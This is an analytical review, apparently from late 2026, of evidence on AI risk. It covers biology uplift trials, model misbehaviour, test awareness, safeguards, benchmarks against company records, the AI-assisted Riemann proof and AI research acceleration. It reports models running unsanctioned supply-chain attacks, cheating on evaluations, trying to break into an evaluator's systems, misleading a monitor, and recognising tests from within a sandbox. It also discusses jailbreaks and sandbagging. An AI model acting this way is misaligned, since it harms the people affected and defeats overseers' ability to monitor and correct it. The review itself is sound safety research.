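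Writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience do laboratory work for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Both groups received training only in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use a language model.

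The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in a model they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.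 In that group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059).

So the trial is poor evidence that AI gave no help, but fairly good evidence that the average help was less than about 2.6-fold. The large gains in computer-based trials did not appear in laboratory work. One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet participants in the AI group found YouTube more helpful than any single model, and they came to see the models as less useful over the eight weeks. The models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, mistakes that a novice may be unable to spot. This fits the theoretical point that one hands-on step can limit a whole plot's chance of success.

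Participants could switch freely between models, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end, so the trial can't show whether stronger models helped more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. A trained biologist with the same tools might gain more than a novice, or might need the help less.

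A developer compared two models directly in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The difference was not significant, but the test could hardly have detected one when 17 of 20 people scored zero. The low scores do suggest that neither model could enable a novice to complete this task in five hours.

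Even a large uplift might raise the danger by less than its size suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the bench trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, and forecasters in the same exercise overestimated the trial's result, predicting 12% success without AI and 27% with it.

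### Whether stronger models behave worse

A misaligned model needs both the ability and the tendency to misbehave before it can cause harm, and one can grow without the other. In UK AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the institute had seen no model attempt it spontaneously. Some models could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when a researcher told them to. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had no evidence of models doing this unprompted either.

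In some respects, stronger models have behaved better. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, such as o3 and Claude 4, resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. General chat models such as GPT-4.1 were more susceptible to misuse. Reasoning about a request may help a model identify its purpose.

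The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in 2026, are mixed. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks insert malicious code into software that other people's systems depend on. Transformer describes cases in which Astra mixed legitimate contributions with malicious ones to win trust, and some in which it acted even though its instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet.

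Both findings can be true. Suppose that in 1,000 tests a model's minor violations fall from 100 to 50 while its serious ones rise from one to five. The total falls by almost half, but the model has become more dangerous. An overall rate is a poor summary when a few kinds of violation could cause most of the harm.

Many recent models game their rewards. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing this, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. UK AISI used an automated monitor that may miss some cases, so it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

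In one evaluation, the institute made a configuration error that left the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A weaker model with the same tendency would probably have given up or failed earlier. Even if the tendency to cheat stays the same from one generation to the next, greater ability can make the consequences worse.

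These results don't form a steady trend. Stronger models have become better at refusing harmful requests from users, but the more worrying results come from long tasks in which a model acts on its own. Developers are giving models more of these tasks, so better refusals may not make up for a lack of improvement in how models behave during them.

### Random errors or consistent aims

The theories of Hubinger and Carlsmith concern models that consistently pursue the wrong aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models actually fail in this way as they get stronger, or whether their failures are more like random blunders. They ran each question many times, usually at least 30, and split the model's error into two parts:

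error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. The researchers then calculated the share of the error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is zero for a model that always picks B when the answer is C, and one for a model whose mistakes are all inconsistent.

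The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more random its errors were. The pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it can't be due only to harder questions needing longer reasoning.

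Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share of mistakes stayed level or rose. That trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

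Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make a deliberate takeover less likely, although industrial accidents can also kill many people.

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is very different from the everyday one. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, of which 30 is bias and 10 is variance, while a larger model has an error of 10, of which 4 is bias and 6 is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 25% for the small model and 60% for the larger one. Yet most people would not call the larger model more of a mess, because it has less bias and less variance.

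The tests also provide little evidence about hidden aims. Their questions have known answers, and the researchers do not believe that training rewarded the models for anything other than giving those answers. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model would learn the faulty goal very well. Hubinger fears that long-horizon training could create this situation. The study is useful evidence about ordinary mistakes and a reason not to assume that a model that fails badly was pursuing a goal.

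Random errors are also easier to correct. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

### When a model recognises the test

Comparing how weaker and stronger models behave in tests is only fair if both are equally likely to believe the situation is real. Suppose two models misbehave in 20% of the situations they take to be real and never in those they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises 10% of the tests, researchers will see it misbehave in 18% of them. If the newer model recognises 60%, they will see it misbehave in only 8%. The newer model will look less than half as bad, although both behave the same in real use.

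An agent can recognise a test by finding out who is running it, without having to guess from the wording of the task. In 2026 UK AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

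Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. During the supply-chain tests, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and UK AISI acknowledges that it might act differently in reality. But the institute also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before they overstepped their limits. A model may be more willing to break the rules if it thinks nothing is at stake, even when it is wrong about that.

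Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse in a test than it really is. It casts more doubt on good results, because bad behaviour at least shows that the model will act that way under some conditions. Researchers can also study what a model does in real use, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than they had expected.

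### Whether safeguards are keeping up

The third premise, that safeguards will not keep pace, is harder to test because safeguards have been improving. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. Yet the institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. In February 2026 it described an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards.

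Better safeguards on closed models also lose much of their value once a downloadable model has the same abilities. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that downloadable models take four to seven months to catch up with closed models on cyber tasks, close to Epoch AI's figure. Downloadable models released between January and September 2025 had taken six to ten months. Even perfect safeguards may therefore keep a given cyber ability away from criminals for only about half a year. Developers of downloadable models can leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI found that this works for models that handle proteins, but that further training may undo it.

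The evidence on AI systems as safety researchers is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small downloadable models. The ten included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power seeking, and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one problem at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their findings.

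The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest one. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

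The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

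Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest. The people had to submit an untested idea, while the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best. Picking the best also inflates the agents' score, because some methods will have done well by luck. The agents' advantage was in easy trial and error, which many safety problems don't allow.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this audit, so its score may overstate the quality of its solution, but the solution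 needed only about 2,400 training examples.

This experiment bears on the dispute over whether each model can help align its successor. The two models are close, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, that gap equals about seven weeks of progress. The result therefore supports the optimists' view if progress comes in many small steps, but it is little evidence of what would happen if AI research sped up and the steps became large.

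The researchers also had to monitor the agents for cheating, which they found in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. They caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring itself.

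People had already identified all ten problems and knew how to measure them. An agent can't work on a failure that nobody has built a benchmark for, and some failures may be too rare or too minor in today's models for anyone to have built one. METR found that models still design poor evaluations, which suggests that people will have to do much of the work of building benchmarks for now.

Chen and colleagues expect safety research to slow down relative to capability research as failures get harder to observe. One chip can run 48 half-hour trials in a day. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for two days, 48 trials would take more than three months. Companies could shorten the wait by running trials in parallel, but the chips would have to come from the same supply they use to build more capable models.

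## Trials and records of real work: is present AI overhyped?

Researchers designed the conditions for the tests in the previous section. Companies and programmers also have records of people using AI for their ordinary work, and the results are often less impressive. Critics who call AI overhyped rely heavily on these results.

### What critics mean by "overhyped"

People who call AI overhyped may mean that present systems do less than their makers claim, that progress is slower than graphs of it suggest, or that the current approach can't lead to human-level ability. Someone can hold one of these views and reject the others, so a person who thinks today's chatbots are oversold may still expect next year's to be very capable.

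In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Gary Marcus, who doubts what present systems can do, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but adds that current AI could not have produced it alone and that it does not mean human-level AI has arrived. The linguist Emily Bender is more dismissive. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, she and Muldowney (2026) call language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and reject the idea that people can use them responsibly.

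Other critics think the graphs, especially METR's chart of the length of tasks that models can finish, exaggerate the pace of progress. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay in Marcus's newsletter, says that METR's researchers built their tasks with care but that the premise of the chart is flawed. It also says that METR's publicity left out the qualifications in the technical paper. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) makes a milder complaint, that the chart lost precision as it became popular. The technologist Ramez Naam has gone furthest in testing the chart against records of real work.

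Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known critic of trying to reach human-level AI through language models. He has argued for years that they are a dead end, and he left Meta to start a company that works on other methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that a growing number of researchers share this view and want new architectures.

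Bender, who wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna, doubts that there is a single approach to judge. She argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies (Bender, 2026). People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, transcribe speech or match photographs of faces, and success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the others. This is a fair criticism of news stories that treat every advance as progress in one technology called "AI". It applies less to measurements of frontier models, because a single model writes code, answers questions about biology and proves theorems.

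Some sceptics have shifted. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, though even their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute did not claim that AI would change little. Marcus has conceded a great deal about mathematics. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system behind an earlier batch of OpenAI's results could be a legitimate step towards human-level AI or a clever use of proof-checking software with no value outside mathematics, but that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell which.

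### Programmers and their output

Sceptics have often cited a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects listed 246 repairs and improvements that their projects needed, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

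The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Benchmark results do not always carry over to real work. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could finish tasks about an hour long half the time, yet in a trial it slowed down people who knew their code well. The trial also showed that users can't reliably judge how much AI helps them, which is a reason to discount the many surveys in which people report large time savings.

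The finding is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, concludes from a follow-up study that newer models speed developers up materially. METR can't say by how much, because the method has stopped working. Some developers refused to take part, or left out certain jobs, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to do the work without it. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's jobs and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds every job that AI speeds up, the trial will show no effect from AI.

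Many developers now also run several AI agents at once. A job may take two hours from start to finish while the developer spends most of that time on other work, so the time per job no longer shows how much the developer gets done. METR is trying other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' logs.

Researchers can count output instead of time, but output is easy to inflate. If a firm orders its developers to make twice as many code changes with AI, they can meet the target partly by making each change smaller.

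Even a real gain in coding can produce a much smaller gain in finished software, because coding is only part of the work. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

AI can be very good at coding and still have a modest effect on how quickly software gets finished. Suppose AI makes coding three times as fast, and coding is 40% of the work of producing a new version of a program. The whole job then becomes only about 36% faster. Even if coding took no time, the job would be only 67% faster, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it.

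Profits are an even weaker measure of what the models can do. A company could get a lot of useful work out of AI and still see no effect on its profits, because competition from rivals with the same tools may force it to pass the savings on to customers, and because the cost of reorganising comes before the benefits.

### How research agents perform at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the most detailed published record of what AI agents do at a company that is good at using them. Its figures cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help finished 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

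Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones. Taken at face value, these results mean that the length of task agents could finish at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

OpenAI cautions against taking its figures quite at face value. Researchers may have changed what they delegate, and a researcher who learns which jobs agents handle well will see better results from the same model. Results could also look worse, since people tend to hand over harder jobs once they trust a tool. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users giving OpenAI's Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. OpenAI compares tasks of similar length, so longer tasks alone would not distort its figures,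 but harder or vaguer ones would.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of task, so a single average is weak evidence of whether an agent can do a particular job. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

"Without human help" is a demanding standard. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in an earlier OpenAI report had needed someone to step in. If that was still true in October, agents and people together finished more than 70% of such tasks. The earlier report also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

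OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily despite the failures. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, four times the figure Fortune reported for mid-August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that each researcher's agents together ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. Both figures measure activity, so an agent that runs all night on a hopeless idea adds as much to them as one that makes a discovery.

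OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were also convinced that AI helped them, so this answer is only moderate evidence that the agents are worth that much. In interviews, the same researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", careless output that someone has to clean up. Of the ideas OpenAI sampled, they credited those behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for the pretraining of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

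### Benchmarks against company records

Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's records to argue that the best-known charts in AI are wrong. Forecasters have used a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how long a task it should be able to complete on METR's tests. Naam compares that estimate with the length of task the same model completes in the company's own work, requiring an 80% success rate in both cases. The estimate is 33 times as long as the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Figures from the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long.

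The benchmark-based estimate for the best model available on 1 September is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' own 80% horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

Much of the 133-fold gap comes from a faulty estimate by forecasters who extended METR's results. METR's own November tests found a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is typically a fifth to a tenth as long. That would put METR's 80% figure at roughly three to five hours, which is still 13 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

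Naam considers three replies to the critique. One is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, which the calculation above supports. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain some of the 133-fold gap, which compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that figure compares each model with itself. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable records.

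The remaining reply is that some of the tasks in the companies' records may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make a bad idea work, or to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. If success falls with task length as it does in OpenAI's October figures, that would cut the measured 80% horizon to just over a third of what it would otherwise be. If more than one in five were impossible, no agent could reach 80% overall at any task length.

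The two sets of human times may also mean different things. METR's times are those of a capable newcomer, who may need five or more times as long as someone who knows the project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the project, a two-hour task at OpenAI could take ten hours or more by METR's standard. This difference and a few impossible tasks could together account for most of a 33-fold gap, but whether they do is unknown. Either explanation would leave METR's chart accurate for what it measures, and Naam would be right that people should not read it as a forecast of what AI will do in their office.

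Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR extrapolations or *AI 2027* predicted. If AI's performance on real work improves more slowly than its benchmark scores, the gap between them will keep widening and the graphs will become increasingly misleading.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's type of curve to the rates for March and October, and treating the tasks in each band as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives these horizons:

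| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures are far shorter than any task in the data, but they are close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. The curves suggest that both sides may be right about different things. The length of task that agents complete half the time has grown about as fast as METR's older measurements would predict, while the length they complete reliably has hardly changed.

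Impossible tasks could produce this pattern too. If a fixed share of delegated tasks can't be completed, better models will keep raising the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon won't rise. Researchers could settle the question by having people attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed. If people also failed them, the apparent unreliability would come from the tasks rather than the agents.

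### The Riemann hypothesis

Claims that AI is overhyped have held up worst in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, states that, apart from some trivial cases, a certain function equals zero only at points on one particular line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's models and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

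Experts did not expect AI's apparent proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which says that certain points all lie on a line. A week earlier, forecasters had predicted a proof in 2035. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that someone at dinner the night before asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, since AI had already proved that the points lie within 3/8 of the line, when they were previously known only to lie within 1/2 of it.

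Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that sceptics can't explain away the Riemann hypothesis as a famous problem that happened to suit AI, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. For years sceptics could give that explanation for AI's results on famous problems, since a company that tries 1,000 open problems and announces the ten it solves has shown less than it appears to.

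Marcus replies that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided the work for months, and that the 250,000-page proof has not yet produced any lessons for mathematics in general. He is right about the human guidance, though Alpöge also says that Claude was far ahead near the end. The complaint about length was out of date within a few days. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, or about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page.

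Other recent results needed less expert guidance. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several from the same ten days in November, including some that a 16-year-old produced on a laptop with a custom set of AI tools. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies.

The need for human guidance is some reassurance to people who fear a model acting on its own, since a model that an expert must steer for months would struggle to carry out a long plan that its developers oppose. It does much less to prevent misuse, because a criminal or a hostile government can supply the guidance.

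The proof is little evidence of how well AI does work that a computer can't check. Lean rejects every false step, so a model can try an enormous number of ideas without anyone reading the failures. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of results in October, some as ordinary manuscripts. The next day it had to withdraw three because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others.

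Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and thinks this includes making better AI. Marcus suspected in October that such methods might have no use outside fields with automatic checks. These positions are closer than their tone suggests, because both depend on what can be checked. They disagree about how much of the work that leads to danger fits that description. Breaking into a computer does, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Running a business for ten years can't be checked quickly, and neither can deciding which research question is worth a year's work.

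### Research that nobody can check automatically

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They note that most measurements of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks. Their CRUX project instead gives agents long, messy assignments, including open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced, and the researchers conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

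This tests research ability more directly than any benchmark, and the result agrees with METR's finding that models could not design useful evaluations. But reviewers at scientific conferences reject most human papers, so a rejection does not show that the agents are far below an ordinary researcher. One round of tests also can't show that a gap is growing. METR's ratings of models' evaluation designs improved over the past year, so open-ended work is probably getting better as well, only more slowly or from a lower starting point. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, which would show the trend.

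The boundary between the two kinds of work can also move. Until recently, other mathematicians had to read a new proof and argue about it. Lean made it possible for a computer to check proofs, and AI then improved very quickly. Developers have a strong incentive to find similar checks for other fields. They may succeed with parts of engineering and AI research, where an experiment gives a measurable result. It is harder to see how to check automatically whether a question is interesting or whether a safety argument has overlooked something.

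### What the shortfall implies about danger

A low level of performance today does not refute a steep trend. If real work lags *k* times behind the benchmarks but improves at the same rate, it will reach any given point later by

*d* × log2(*k*)

where *d* is the doubling time. A 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, which is 18 months at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months and about three years at its older rate of seven. Critics are right that this matters. A delay of 18 months would be enough to build a safeguard that takes 18 months, if somebody started now.

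The rate of improvement matters more. Suppose again that AI becomes dangerous once it can do jobs that take a skilled person 320 hours. METR's longest horizon, 27 hours, would reach that level in about 13 months at its current rate. OpenAI's 50% horizon for delegated work, starting from just over two hours and doubling every five months, would take three years. The 80% horizon, starting from 16 minutes and doubling every 19 months, would take about 16 years. These records are too short to forecast that far ahead, but the three results show why people who look at the same company's data can disagree so much about how urgent the problem is.

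How reliable an AI must be to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. An attacker who can discard failures only needs the AI to succeed occasionally. A model trying to escape human control might get very few chances, and if one mistake would expose it, it would need to be much more reliable than current agents. So the evidence that reliability improves slowly weakens the case for fearing a takeover more than it weakens the case for fearing misuse.

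Modest economic effects are an even weaker guide to danger, because a criminal can use a model without waiting for institutions to adapt. A model could also be dangerous in one field, such as hacking, while adding almost nothing to a typical firm's profits.

Even the critics who think least of AI's abilities don't necessarily consider it harmless. Bender and Muldowney object to harms that they see as built into the systems and the companies behind them, whether or not the systems are clever. In *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), Dan Kagan-Kans worries that many people on the political left have come to hate, mock and ignore AI, and are neglecting a threat to people's livelihoods that would normally be at the centre of their politics.

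A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good results in practice, as METR's trial and the rejected research papers both show. A forecaster who goes straight from rising scores to a prediction about laboratories or governments skips the step that most needs evidence, which is showing that the scores carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, applies the same scepticism to the idea that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate.

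If firms fail to turn impressive models into earnings, lenders may stop financing larger ones, which could slow AI. In the subtitle of an essay on the Riemann proof, Marcus asks why such a triumph was not rescuing the stock market.

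## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

A trend line fitted to past models mostly shows how fast AI improves when people do the research. If AI does more of that research, the next models may arrive sooner than the line suggests. Suppose again that a safeguard takes 18 months to build and that capability doubles every seven months. To be ready in time, work on the safeguard has to start when capability is about 1/6 of the danger level. If progress were twice as fast, work would have to start at about 1/35 of that level, when models would look far less dangerous.

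Recursive self-improvement usually means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more strictly, for a system that could design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. The weaker kind could still speed up progress long before then.

### When the loop accelerates

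A simple growth model shows what has to be true for the loop to speed up. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute. Its growth rate is

*g* = *L*^*a* × *K*^(1−*a*) / *A*^*b*

*L* is the amount of research labour by people or AI, and *K* is the compute available for experiments. The exponent *a* sets how much labour matters compared with compute. The exponent *b* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

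Now suppose that AI does most of the labour, so that *L* rises by a factor of 2^*m* every time *A* doubles. If *K* stays the same, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by

2^(*a* × *m* − *b*)

The loop accelerates when *a* × *m* is greater than *b*. The table shows what happens if *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and the first doubling takes eight months. These values are only for illustration.

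| *m* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5.7 months | 4 months | 2.8 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 9.5 months | 11.3 months | 13.5 months |

In the first row, *A* would become infinite after about 27 months. That can't happen, so some other limit would have to stop the growth first. In the last row, progress slows down even though AI does most of the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

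Compute can also limit the loop, because AI can supply more labour but can't directly supply more chips. With *a* at 0.5, ten times the labour makes research only 3.2 times as fast. Even that may be an overestimate, because in the formula labour can replace compute without limit. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, more labour adds nothing once all the chips are in use. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that Manhattan Project physicists who thought twice as fast would not have had an atomic bomb in half the time.

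Slow experiments have a similar effect. A large training run takes months however quickly its designers think, and a better model can't help with research until its training is finished. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss another source of delay, the real-world testing that held back self-driving cars. Products such as travel-booking agents may need such testing too, and people may not want to take part in it. The need for testing should slow AI that operates in the outside world more than AI that improves other AI inside a company's data centres.

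The model can't be used to find out which row of the table the industry is in, so somebody has to measure how fast a company's AI models are improving and work out why.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best attempt to measure this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

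The data covered models that Anthropic had never released, and METR could date each one from the day most employees got access. But METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

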